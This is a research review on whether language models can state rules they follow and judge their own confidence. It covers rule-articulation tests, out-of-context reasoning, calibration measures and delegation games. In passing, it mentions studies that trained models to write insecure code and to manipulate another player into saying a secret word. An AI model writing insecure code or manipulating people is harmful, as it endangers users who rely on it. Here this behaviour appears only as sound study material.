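Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, did ask for the rule. They finished most of the work by June 2023, and it is now mainly of historical interest, but it remains the clearest report of a model that classified well and could not explain how. Their dataset, ArticulateRules, has 29 kinds of rule, such as "contains the word W" or "does not start with the word W". Each classification problem gives the model dozens of five-word strings labelled true or false, then one more to label. In the direct tests, the model is also given labelled strings, but it either chooses between two descriptions of the rule or writes its own.

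Sherburn and colleagues also needed to know whether a model was following the rule or another pattern that usually gave the same answers. This is Shanks and St. John's information criterion. To test it, they altered some of the strings, for example by changing the capitalization, putting spaces inside the key word or inserting a false instruction.

The first test used no fine-tuning and covered the three rules that each model classified best. GPT-3 labelled 99% of ordinary strings and 90% of altered ones correctly, but only 7% of its written descriptions of the rules were right. GPT-4 labelled 100% and 93% correctly and described the rule correctly in 72% of cases.

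They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on 300 classification problems and a further 500 with altered strings. On the ten kinds of rule that it had learned best, it now labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly. It wrote no correct description in 200 attempts. In the two-way choice it averaged about 54%, barely better than guessing. Finally, Sherburn and colleagues trained it on correct descriptions of some rules and tested it on others that they had held back. Results for six of the ten show how uneven the effect was:

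| Rule | Right choice of two, before and after practice | Right written description, before and after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Contains W | 60%, 95% | 0%, 5% |
| Contains W and a digit | 68%, 76% | 0%, 15% |
| Contains two given words in sorted order | 81%, 50% | 0%, 40% |
| Ends with W | 44%, 57% | 0%, 0% |
| Does not contain W | 17%, 92% | 0%, 0% |
| Does not start with W | 8%, 73% | 0%, 0% |

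The multiple-choice scores complicate the apparently very large dissociation between GPT-3's classification, which was over 90% correct, and its descriptions, none of which were correct. A model that knew nothing would choose the correct description half the time. On "does not start with W", GPT-3 chose the wrong description in 11 cases out of 12, so it was not choosing at random and may have preferred descriptions without "not". Practice on other rules raised the score to 73%. Either the first test had missed what GPT-3 could already recognise, or the practice taught it a new skill of comparing descriptions with strings.

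GPT-3's written descriptions also showed partial knowledge that the scoring did not credit, similar to what Reber's subjects knew about letter pairs. After practice, the model often named the right word but the wrong rule. For example, it described strings that ended in "sharp" as containing "sharp" and a noun. A wrong description could accurately report the rule the model was using only if it matched the model's own behaviour. Sherburn and colleagues read hundreds of the wrong descriptions and found none that did.

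It is less certain that GPT-3 was following the intended rules. Sherburn and colleagues left one type of alteration out of the training and then tested the model on it. Accuracy passed 90% on all ten rules when the omitted type was inserted instructions, on six when it was inserted spaces, and on only three when it was added formatting marks. Similarly, *MatheMagic* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, after fine-tuning on thousands of small sets of examples, had picked up superficial patterns instead of a general ability to find rules. If GPT-3 was partly relying on such patterns, its failure to state the intended rule is weaker evidence of a dissociation.

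Sherburn and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that fine-tuning may have only added a linear classifier at the end of the network. Such a classifier multiplies each of the network's final activations (the values the network computes from the text) by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a label based on the total. It could produce the right label without affecting what the model writes about the rule. This is possible, but GPT-3 could hardly describe the rules before fine-tuning either, so an added classifier would explain little of its failure to describe them afterwards.

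The experiment also resembles Reber's less than it appears to, because every request for a description still came with 32 labelled strings. GPT-3 needed the strings because the key word changed from problem to problem and only they showed what it was. Fine-tuning had taught the model to work out labels from examples, but the model still had to get each particular rule from the prompt. GPT-3 therefore failed to describe the rule even with the examples in its prompt. That shows a poor ability to describe rules, but we can't infer from it what a model can report from its weights alone.

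Later work has been more favourable to models' explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) scores an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, and finds that explanations help. This scoring would also give some credit for a partly correct rule.

### Reports from the weights alone

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, met both conditions that Reber's experiment requires. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between known cities and an unknown city labelled, for example, "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the unknown one, and no single statement gave the answer. When the prompt contained only the question, the model named the right city 56% of the time on average.

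In another task, the model was trained on about 96,000 lines of computer code, many of which gave one input and one output of a function with a meaningless six-letter name. When asked what a function computed, the model could write the definition of most of the simple functions, but it did poorly on those that both multiplied and added. None of the training examples for these tasks included a request to name a city or define a function.

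GPT-3.5 probably learned the unnamed city's identity during fine-tuning, rather than recalling the distances and working out the answer only when asked. Treutlein and colleagues also tested the model without fine-tuning, putting up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt instead. It did worse than the fine-tuned model on all five of their tasks and essentially failed on three. They had not tried to optimise the prompted version and did not let the model reason in writing, so the comparison does not prove that fine-tuning is generally better. But if GPT-3.5 could not identify a city without written reasoning when the distances were in its prompt, it is unlikely to have done so by recalling them from memory.

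Betley and colleagues extended this to habits in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, report that Betley's models that had learned only to pick the risky of two options could, in some circumstances, describe themselves as risky. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code, or to play a game in which they lead the other player to say a secret word without saying it themselves, and did not train any of the models to describe their behavior.

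Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, then looked for the smallest change that produces such reports. A layer of a network multiplies its incoming activations x by a matrix of weights W. Bozoukov and colleagues left W alone and trained a small addition to one layer, made from two lists of numbers, a and b:

h = Wx + α(a·x)b.

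Here h is the layer's output, α is a fixed scale, and a·x is a single number. The addition is called a rank-1 change because, for any input, it can only add a multiple of the same vector b to the output. If x and h each contain 4,000 numbers, W has 16 million weights and the addition has 8,000.

With this change, Bozoukov and colleagues classed 100% of answers about risk as self-aware, 85% of those about insecure code, and 66% and 56% of those about two secret words. A much larger change across all layers gave 100%, 82%, 72% and 68%, in the same order. They also tried leaving the weights unchanged and adding one fixed vector to the activations. The best vectors, trained on examples of the behaviour and not on self-descriptions, gave 100%, 87%, 66% and 61%. The vectors for risk and insecure code pointed in unrelated directions. Adding one while asking about the other habit produced self-aware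 answers only 10–22% of the time, so these models had not acquired a general ability to observe themselves.

A fixed vector could explain the reports simply. If it pushes the model towards the idea of risk, the model would favour both the risky option in a choice and the word "risk" in an answer, so it could describe its habit correctly without having observed it. A separate problem is that the description may be merely generic. Bozoukov and colleagues also give no figures for how often the altered models behaved in the trained way, so there is no indirect test to compare with their direct one.

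### Why GPT-3 failed where later models succeeded

The number of weights does not explain the difference. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and failed, while Gemma-2-9B, which described its preference for risk, has about 9 billion. But Gemma was a later model, and its developers had trained it to follow instructions. The GPT-3 model that Sherburn and colleagues used had no such training.

Better models seem to report more of what they have learned. Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same fine-tuning on four tasks. In three of them, GPT-4 was no better at the training task but did better on questions that tested whether it could report the hidden facts behind the task or use them in other ways. Weak models can also be better at reporting what they have learned than at acting on it. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented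 chatbots, one of which always answers in German. Given enough data, small models could recall the descriptions, but they improved less at acting on them.

The type of rule probably matters more. A model that always takes the risky option does the same thing in every training example, so a constant push can produce the whole habit. A rule such as "ends with 'sharp'" requires different answers to different strings, and a constant push would only make the model say "true" more often. Models can report some conditional rules. GPT-3.5 defined many of the functions it had learned, but each function had its own name, which appeared in thousands of training examples and again in the question.

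In one task, Treutlein and colleagues removed the function names and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on outputs that came sometimes from one function and sometimes from another. The model learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. When it had to pick out the two functions from a list of five, it did better than the baseline but still poorly. Of all these results, this one is closest to Reber's, because the examples were no longer available and the model was much better at predicting outputs than at reporting the functions behind them. The direct test was strict, because the model got no credit for finding only one of the two functions.

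Having an everyday word for the behaviour may also help. Bozoukov and colleagues could ask "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and accept one word, whereas Sherburn and colleagues needed a precise sentence. The secret-word game, which has no everyday name, produced the lowest scores in the rank-1 study. But GPT-3.5 could define functions like x + 883, which have no everyday name either, so a short expression in familiar notation seems to be enough.

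These experiments differ in the model, the rule and the form of the question, so none of them isolates the effect of having a common name for the rule. A fair test would fine-tune one model on a familiar tendency and on an arbitrary rule that it learns equally well, then ask about both in the same format with nothing else in the prompt. The same doubt applies to Reber's subjects, because a finite-state grammar has no common name either. Some of what they failed to report may have been knowledge they had no words for.

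## Can the mathematics of human confidence ratings be applied to a model's answers?

A subject can give confidence ratings without putting a rule into words. Psychologists analyse these ratings in several ways, and researchers have begun to apply the same methods to language models, sometimes for questions they do not fit.

### Calibration and sensitivity

Calibration is how closely average stated confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) uses two imaginary models to show how differently a model can score on the two measures. Model A gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time, and gives 95% confidence to its right answers and 60% to its wrong ones.

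The usual score for calibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, you group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Model A has a single group with no gap, so its error is zero. Model B has a gap of 5 points on 80% of its answers and 60 points on the other 20%, so its error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16 points. Model A gets the better score, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check, whereas a user of Model B could find every mistake by checking the answers rated 60%. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, compares a subject like Model A to a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every day.

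The zero-correlation criterion concerns sensitivity. Model A meets it because its confidence never varies and so cannot correlate with accuracy. The guessing criterion concerns calibration at the bottom of the confidence scale.

Many studies measure sensitivity with an ordinary correlation between confidence and accuracy. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that this correlation also depends on how readily a subject gives high ratings. The cautious and bold subjects in the earlier example of 100 strings have the same knowledge, but the correlation is 0.17 for the cautious subject and 0.34 for the bold one.

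### The area under the type-2 curve

Psychologists call the answer itself a type-1 judgement and the rating of that answer a type-2 judgement. Suppose that a model gives two right answers, with confidence 0.9 and 0.7, and two wrong ones, with confidence 0.8 and 0.4. The experimenter picks a threshold, counts every answer at or above it as high-confidence, and then repeats this for each possible threshold:

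| Threshold | Right answers counted as high-confidence | Wrong answers counted as high-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 0.8 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.7 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.4 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The type-2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of right answers on the vertical axis against the share of wrong answers on the horizontal axis. Here the curve has a height of 0.5 over the left half of the graph and 1 over the right half, so the area under it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

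The area is also the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Here, only one of the four pairs of a right and a wrong answer is in the wrong order (0.7 for the right answer, 0.8 for the wrong one), so the area is 3/4. An area of 0.5 means that confidence does no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report an area of 0.778 for GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions.

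Adding the same amount to every rating changes the calibration but not the order of the answers, so the area stays the same. This requires a scale with several levels. With only two levels there is a single threshold, and the area depends on where the subject puts it. The area is 0.59 for the cautious subject and 0.67 for the bold one.

The area also depends on how well the subject does the task. Someone who answers at chance is right only by luck and cannot tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Signal detection theory gives the largest area a subject could reach in a two-way task, assuming that both kinds of item vary equally and the subject favours neither answer. This maximum is 0.50 at 50% accuracy, about 0.63 at 65%, and about 0.86 at 90%.

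This weakens the zero-correlation criterion, because people in grammar experiments usually get between 60% and 70% of answers right. With 100 answers, the standard error of the area is about 0.06, so a person with 65% accuracy who used all the available evidence when rating would have an expected area only about two standard errors above 0.5. Someone who used somewhat less of the evidence would often show no significant relation between confidence and accuracy, and so would seem to have implicit knowledge even though their ratings were informative.

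### Meta-d′ and its ratio to d′

Maniscalco and Lau introduced meta-d′ in 2012 to take task performance into account. It applies to decisions between two kinds of item, such as grammatical and ungrammatical strings. An ideal observer would be more confident the further the evidence from an item, such as its familiarity, lay from the response criterion, so d′ and the criterion together determine the observer's whole type-2 curve. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would have needed to produce a real subject's ratings, and the experimenter can calculate it from those ratings.

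Because both values are in the same units, the experimenter can divide meta-d′ by d′ to measure efficiency. If a subject has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.4, the ratio is 0.7. Fleming and Lau interpret this as a loss of 30% of the evidence between the decision and the rating. The ratio can exceed 1 if the subject gains information after answering, for example by noticing a mistake.

The correction is imperfect. Dayan cites studies in which the ratio still varied with task performance and with subjects' general tendency to be confident. The ratio also does not rise when a subject makes finer distinctions on the confidence scale, and it can take extreme values when d′ is close to zero.

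### Three language models on two-way tasks

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied meta-d′ to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In three separate tasks, each model judged whether a text was positive or negative (20,000 items), whether a sentence came from speech or writing (10,000 items), and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence (10,000 items). Every item began a new conversation, and the model gave its answer together with a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

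| Model and task | d′ | Area under type-2 curve | Meta-d′/d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5, speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5, missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek, speech or writing | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek, missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Mistral, positive or negative | 3.27 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
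| Mistral, speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mistral, missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

All nine ratios were below 1, so the models' ratings never reflected all the evidence behind their answers. But the nine areas were all reliably above 0.5, so none of this knowledge is implicit by the zero-correlation criterion.

The choice of measure changes some of the conclusions. GPT-5's ratio hardly changed between tasks, but its area varied from 0.73 to 0.87, rising and falling with d′. The area alone could suggest that GPT-5 knew its own errors much better in some tasks than in others. DeepSeek judging positive and negative text had a larger area than Mistral judging speech and writing, but a smaller ratio. DeepSeek's task was easier, with a d′ of 3.24 against 2.30.

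Task difficulty does not fully explain the low areas. An ideal observer with Mistral's d′ of 1.24 in the missing-word task could reach an area of about 0.70, but Mistral reached only 0.55. The models used the full rating scale only for positive and negative text, and Mistral sometimes used little more than two of the five levels. When most answers have the same rating, most pairs are tied, which also pulls the area towards 0.5.

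Servajean and Servajean ran the tasks again without ratings, and told the models that one of the two answers would be very risky if wrong. GPT-5 always became more reluctant to give the risky answer. In the missing-word task, its criterion went from about 0 to −1.4 when one answer was risky and to 0.8 when the other was. The other two models usually shifted in the right direction too, but by less. Since a sentence in the prompt can shift a model's response criterion, it is better to use measures that separate the criterion from sensitivity. In some cases GPT-5's d′ also changed, so the separation was not always clean.

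### Why the ratio fails for open questions

People mostly ask language models open questions, such as which river runs through Vienna. Answering these doesn't involve choosing between two kinds of item, so there is no hit rate or false alarm rate from which to calculate d′. Researchers can still calculate it by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two kinds of item and the model's level of confidence as the response. Cacioli objects that d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio will be close to 1 however well the model's confidence tracks its correctness.

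An earlier version of his own paper used the ratio in this way. When he looked at the values again, they ranked the models and conditions in almost the same order as how widely confidence varied among wrong answers compared with right ones (a rank correlation of 0.95). The values were therefore measuring a failure of the equal-variance assumption rather than metacognitive efficiency.

Servajean and Servajean also prefer to reserve meta-d′ for two-way tasks where possible. Multiple-choice questions can sometimes be converted into two-way ones. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Wang and colleagues did this before comparing confidence with task performance. Free answers are harder to convert because someone has to supply the wrong alternatives, and their difficulty will affect d′.

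For open questions, Cacioli replaced the ratio with a measure that Dayan had proposed:

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct).

H(correct) is the entropy of the scores, which measures how uncertain we are that an answer is correct before we see its confidence. It is 1 bit if half the answers are correct and 0 if all of them are. I(correct; confidence) is the mutual information, which measures how much seeing the confidence reduces that uncertainty on average. The result is 0 for Model A and 1 for Model B.

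Dayan calculates the mutual information between confidence and accuracy for a person who judged which way a striped patch was tilted. The person was right on 855 of 998 trials, which gives an entropy of 0.593 bits. When confidence was high, 415 of 420 answers were right, and the entropy was 0.093 bits. When it was low, 440 of 578 were right, and the entropy was 0.793 bits. Subtracting the average of these two entropies, weighted by number of trials, from 0.593 leaves 0.094 bits of mutual information. Knowing the person's confidence therefore removed about 16% (0.094/0.593) of the uncertainty about whether an answer was right.

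This calculation requires no two-way decision and no assumption about how the evidence is distributed. But it ignores the direction of the relationship, so a model that was consistently more confident in its wrong answers would also score well. It also doesn't adjust for task performance as meta-d′/d′ does. Dividing by H(correct) compares confidence with perfect knowledge of one's errors, which an observer with imperfect evidence cannot have. Dayan's alternative divides by the score of an ideal observer with the same d′, but that again requires a d′.

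### Cacioli's four models and the faulty scorer

Cacioli tested two versions of Llama-3-8B (a base version and one tuned to follow instructions), Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. These are small, older models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and he leaves open whether the results hold for larger ones. Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, both collections of factual questions. The models answered every question at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words.

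The models did not rate their confidence. Cacioli used string probability, the probability that a language model assigns to a piece of text, which an experimenter can read from its outputs without asking it anything. He averaged the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer, so that long answers would not get low values merely for being long:

confidence = (1/L) Σ log p(token),

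where L is the number of tokens. He then sorted the values into eight levels.

A program scored the answers by comparing them with a list of correct ones, and it had a serious fault. It often rejected an answer that gave the right name inside a longer sentence. When people checked 1,200 answers by hand, they found that the program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because some models wrote at greater length. Cacioli corrected the program and published new results in July 2026. The table gives TriviaQA figures before and after the correction:

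| Model | Accuracy before, after | Information measure before, after | Area after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 base | 42.8%, 47.8% | 0.292, 0.300 | 0.85 |
| Mistral | 42.7%, 56.0% | 0.328, 0.206 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3 instruction-tuned | 54.3%, 58.4% | 0.276, 0.263 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2 | 60.0%, 62.7% | 0.143, 0.151 | 0.76 |

The earlier version reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was, and this held across the ranking of all four models. Most of this pattern came from Mistral, whose measured accuracy was 13 points too low and whose confidence appeared to be the most informative when it was really third. Its confidence may have seemed more informative than it was because its long and short answers differed in average probability. If so, confidence would have predicted the program's mistakes as well as the model's.

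After the correction, the rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness is −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on Natural Questions. With only four models, a third of random orderings would give a correlation of at least 0.80 in either direction. There is therefore no longer good evidence of an inverse relation, and Cacioli has withdrawn the claim.

The differences between models remained. On TriviaQA, the most informative model's confidence removed about twice as much uncertainty as the least informative model's (0.300 against 0.151). On Natural Questions, Mistral scored lower than Gemma in the corrected table (0.085 against 0.108), although the abstract still describes Gemma as the least informative on both sets of questions. Confidence was least informative about science and technology for all four models. Raising the temperature made every model less accurate but hardly changed the information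 measure for three of them. For the base version of Llama-3, confidence became more informative as accuracy fell.

The practical result also held. Keeping only the half of the answers with the highest confidence raises accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% for the base Llama-3 and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma. The more informative a model's confidence was, the more its accuracy rose. This is less independent support than it seems, because both numbers measure how well the same confidence values separate the same right and wrong answers.

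The new measure also ranked the models in the same order as the area did on both sets of questions, and Cacioli accepts that the area would have supported the same conclusions. More importantly, every type-2 measure depends on the scoring. Free answers, unlike letter strings, need a judge, and the judge's errors can be mistaken for facts about a model's self-knowledge. In a further check, 18.4% of the answers that the corrected scoring program rejected were right, and this rate still differed between models.

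### Stated confidence and the choice of scale

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to state their confidence as a number when answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, school mathematics problems and questions that invite common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the three numbers each model used most made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini gave 68% of its answers a rating of 100, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

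Changing the scale's range did not spread out the models' ratings. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, the ratings bunched even more tightly near the top. On a scale from 0 to 73, GPT-5.2 still chose a multiple of five 77% of the time. On a scale from 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's ratings fell well outside the range. Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to how often round numbers appear in training text. Many of these ratings seem to be default numbers rather than estimates made for each answer.

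They also tried scales from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and added a seventh model, Llama-3-8B. The 0–20 scale gave the highest meta-d′/d′ for all seven models. Compared with the usual 0–100 scale, it raised the ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama-4-Maverick. The 0–5 scale gave the lowest meta-d′ for every model. In people, by contrast, a two-level scale revealed a link between confidence and accuracy in grammar learning that a finer scale did not.

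It is less clear that the 0–20 scale makes models better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The knowledge questions have four options and the mathematics problems have free numerical answers, so Cacioli's objection applies. In Dai and Wang's formulas as written, d′ and meta-d′ are both calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers whose confidence exceeds a threshold, and only the threshold differs. The ratio therefore compares two measures of the same confidence ratings, and its departures from 1 do not measure lost evidence.

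Their meta-d′ is also what Fleming and Lau call type-2 d′, which can change only because a subject becomes more or less willing to give high ratings. A new scale could easily have that effect. On the 0–20 scale, for example, only 19 and 20 exceed a threshold of 0.9. The experiment shows that the scale affects measured sensitivity, but comparing the areas under the type-2 curve for each scale would better test whether the ratings become more informative.

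Clustering also makes calibration scores unstable. For the same GPT-5.2 answers on the 0–100 scale, the expected calibration error was 8.2 points when Dai and Wang divided the scale into equal intervals and 5.1 when they divided the answers into equal-sized groups.

### Which measure to use in a grammar test

A grammar test requires a two-way decision, so meta-d′/d′ is valid if the model rates its confidence in each answer and classifies well above chance. It would not have worked for o3-mini in Ma and Xu's word-order task, where the model rejected so many sentences that its d′ was close to zero or impossible to estimate.

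If the test uses open questions, such as asking a model to name a city or write a function, both the area and the information measure can be used. The area is easier to interpret and shows whether accuracy rises or falls with confidence, but it is safe for comparing models or tasks only when their accuracy is similar. The information measure needs a separate check that accuracy rises with confidence, which Cacioli made. It also needs a correction for small samples, in which chance patterns inflate it. Cacioli estimated this error by shuffling the confidence values 2,000 times, then subtracted it.

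Calibration matters when someone will treat a stated percentage as the actual chance that an answer is right. It has no clear meaning for ratings from 1 to 5, and it cannot show whether a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Whether string probability is a report

The zero-correlation criterion was designed for ratings people give when asked how sure they are. String probability is a by-product of writing the answer. The model computes a probability for each possible next token to choose one, and the experimenter records the probabilities of the chosen tokens. The model has not been asked to assess its answer and has not given an assessment. Cacioli describes the measure as one of fluency, and says that a high score does not mean that a model "knows that it knows" in any deep sense.

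The simple recurrent network that Cleeremans and McClelland trained in 1991 had no means of report, but it also produced graded predictions of what came next. We would have to treat these predictions as reports if we treated string probability as one. If the stronger predictions were right more often, as one would expect after successful training, the network would fail the zero-correlation criterion and we would have to call its knowledge explicit. Psychologists would not reason this way about people. If subjects answered faster when they were right, their speed would predict their accuracy, but this alone would not show that they knew which answers were right.

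String probability therefore belongs with the indirect tests. Steyvers and Peters report that it usually separates right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does, and they interpret this as a difference between what models internally "know" and what they express. A dissociation would look like this. The clustering that Dai and Wang found is a reason for caution, because a model that rates its confidence at 95 or 100 for almost every answer will seem to lack self-knowledge even if it could have shown some on another scale.

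Other methods fall between string probability and a stated rating. Kadavath and colleagues introduced one in 2022, in which the model answers a question and is then asked separately whether its answer is true. The experimenter reads the probability the model assigns to "true". This is closer to a report than string probability is, because the second question is about the answer, but the graded value still comes from the model's outputs and not from anything it states. Comparing all three measures on the same answers would help show whether information is missing when the model assesses its answer or is lost only when it has to choose a number.

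## Can betting, withdrawing and delegating replace asking?

A subject can give a confidence rating only if it can understand the question "How sure are you?" Monkeys can't, so researchers test whether a monkey can judge its own memory by giving it a choice. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* describes the usual arrangement. The monkey can take a memory test, which earns a larger reward if the answer is right, or decline the test for a smaller, certain reward. A monkey that can tell whether it remembers should decline more often when it has forgotten, much as a person would say "I don't remember".

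Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, showed monkeys an image and then sometimes let them decline a memory test on it. According to *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, they were right more often on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take. If they had declined at random, they would have done equally well on both.

*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) discusses other explanations for such results. The animal may have learned that some kinds of trial go badly, and avoid them without consulting its memory. If the test and the option to decline it appear together, an animal that feels no pull towards any answer may decline by default. Researchers can prevent this by offering the choice before the test, as Hampton did. But when others did so in experiments with orangutans and gorillas, only one animal in each still avoided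 the hard trials. Even when a result is well controlled, the animal may be acting on its uncertainty without knowing that it is uncertain, a possibility that Subias and colleagues take from the psychologist Josef Perner.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) applies the method to language models, which, unlike the method's earlier subjects, readily describe their own states. Because models learned to do this from human writing, a convincing self-report may be an imitation. Ackerman therefore ignored their self-reports and tested whether they made better choices than they could have made without some knowledge of their own answers.

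### The Delegate Game

Each model first took a test that recorded which questions it got right. In the game, it saw a record of 50 other questions, which showed its own answers and whether an invented teammate had been right. For each new question, it could either answer or delegate to the teammate, and its goal was to get the team as many right answers as possible.

Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025. He used 447 multiple-choice science questions and 500 short-answer factual questions, and also converted each set into the other format to separate the effect of subject from that of format. Neither subject nor format made a significant difference.

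A model could do well by delegating questions that look hard, so Ackerman measured outward signs of difficulty, such as the question's length, topic and share of non-alphabetic characters. Where a model returned probabilities, he also asked it what percentage of college-educated people would get the question right. He then calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly two variables are related after allowing for these signs.

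The highest partial correlation between answering correctly on the first test and choosing to answer in the game was 0.3. Many models showed a reliable relation on some of the question sets, but few did on all four. This measure is strict, because a model may be sure of a wrong answer. Ackerman also used entropy, here the model's uncertainty over the answer options on the first test. The best model's decisions had a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 with entropy. Newer models generally did better.

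The models' choices to delegate carried some information that asking them directly did not reveal. When Ackerman asked the models how confident they were, their ratings usually followed the outward signs of difficulty more closely than their delegations did, and followed entropy less closely. Choices in a simpler game, where the model could pass on a question or risk losing a point, also followed the outward signs more closely than choices in the Delegate Game did. Another possible flaw in the Delegate Game is that a candidate answer and the signal to delegate compete to be the next token, as in the animal tests that show both options at once. When the model first chose whether to delegate and answered later, the relation between delegation and entropy weakened but did not disappear.

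The models made poor use of whatever they knew. If a model delegates the right questions, the team should score higher than either member alone, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved this, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another. Nearly 30% of the outward signs that reliably predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For instance, several models delegated more of the questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes added explanations, and in these it gave its earlier score as 22% once and 64% another time, although the record contained no such score.

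### The Second Chance Game

The second game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the first test and is told that its earlier answer was wrong, whether or not it was. It must then give a different answer without seeing the earlier one, so it has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version as a baseline, in which he instead told the model that its response had been lost in transmission and asked it to choose again. Suppose a model changes 20% of its answers under this wording and 50% when told it was wrong. The difference is 30 percentage points out of a possible 80, so its score is 0.375. Most models scored above zero on at least some question sets, but even the best changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

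Ackerman then checked whether the models could have raised their scores in other ways. A model that chose at random would do no better than chance on the questions it originally got wrong, and a model that looked for an implausible option would not favour its original second choice. A model that made its answers noisier would show higher entropy in the game. On the multiple-choice versions, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers more than the baseline, and none of these strategies explained the changes in either subject. One small Gemini model passed every check, but only on the science questions.

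These checks don't show that the model recognised the answer as its own. If it was told that somebody had answered wrongly, it could avoid the most obvious option, which would usually be the one it had chosen. Another control could attribute the wrong answer to a different system. If the model avoided its own first choice just as often, the game would have measured which option seems obvious to it rather than what it knows about itself.

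Ackerman does not mention process dissociation, but the game resembles the half of Jacoby's procedure in which people try to avoid what they have learned. The scoring is similar too. Jacoby estimated control as how often people produced the learned material when trying to use it, minus how often they produced it when trying to avoid it. In the example above, the model repeats its answer 80% of the time under the neutral wording and 50% of the time when it should avoid that answer, and the difference is the same 30 points.

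The comparison with people does not hold when a model fails to change its answer. A person who produces a learned sequence while trying to avoid it may be unable to control that knowledge. A model that repeats its answer may instead be treating the claim that it was wrong as false, often correctly. Every model changed its answer more readily when it had been uncertain at first. Ackerman takes this pattern as a sign that models simulate themselves differently from people, but it would also appear if the models were resisting false corrections.

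No published experiment seems to run the full procedure on a language model. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) comes close by comparing how models respond to repeated words. Repetition helped base models regardless of the amount of text between repetitions. In instruction-tuned models, the effect depended on that amount, and repetition could interfere instead of helping. The paper treats the first pattern as automatic processing and the second as controlled. An experimenter could run the full procedure by fine-tuning a model on grammatical strings, then asking it in new conversations to write strings that resemble them and strings that do not.

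### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models 524 items in six tasks, which covered skills such as learning invented words, interpreting what people mean and comparing quantities. In five tasks, the model answered each item and then had to keep or withdraw its answer, and to bet or not bet that it was right. The main score is

P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right),

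the share of wrong answers that the model withdraws minus the share of right ones.

Cacioli describes three profiles. In the first, five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept at least 95% of their answers on average, whether right or wrong. In the second, eight models averaged at least 15 points, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 39.4. Only DeepSeek-R1 fit the third, withdrawing 91–99% of its answers although it got every item right in four of the five tasks. Cacioli suggests that R1's long written reasoning raised enough doubts to make it withdraw as a general policy. But Qwen 80B Think also reasons at length, and it was among the five models that kept nearly all their answers.

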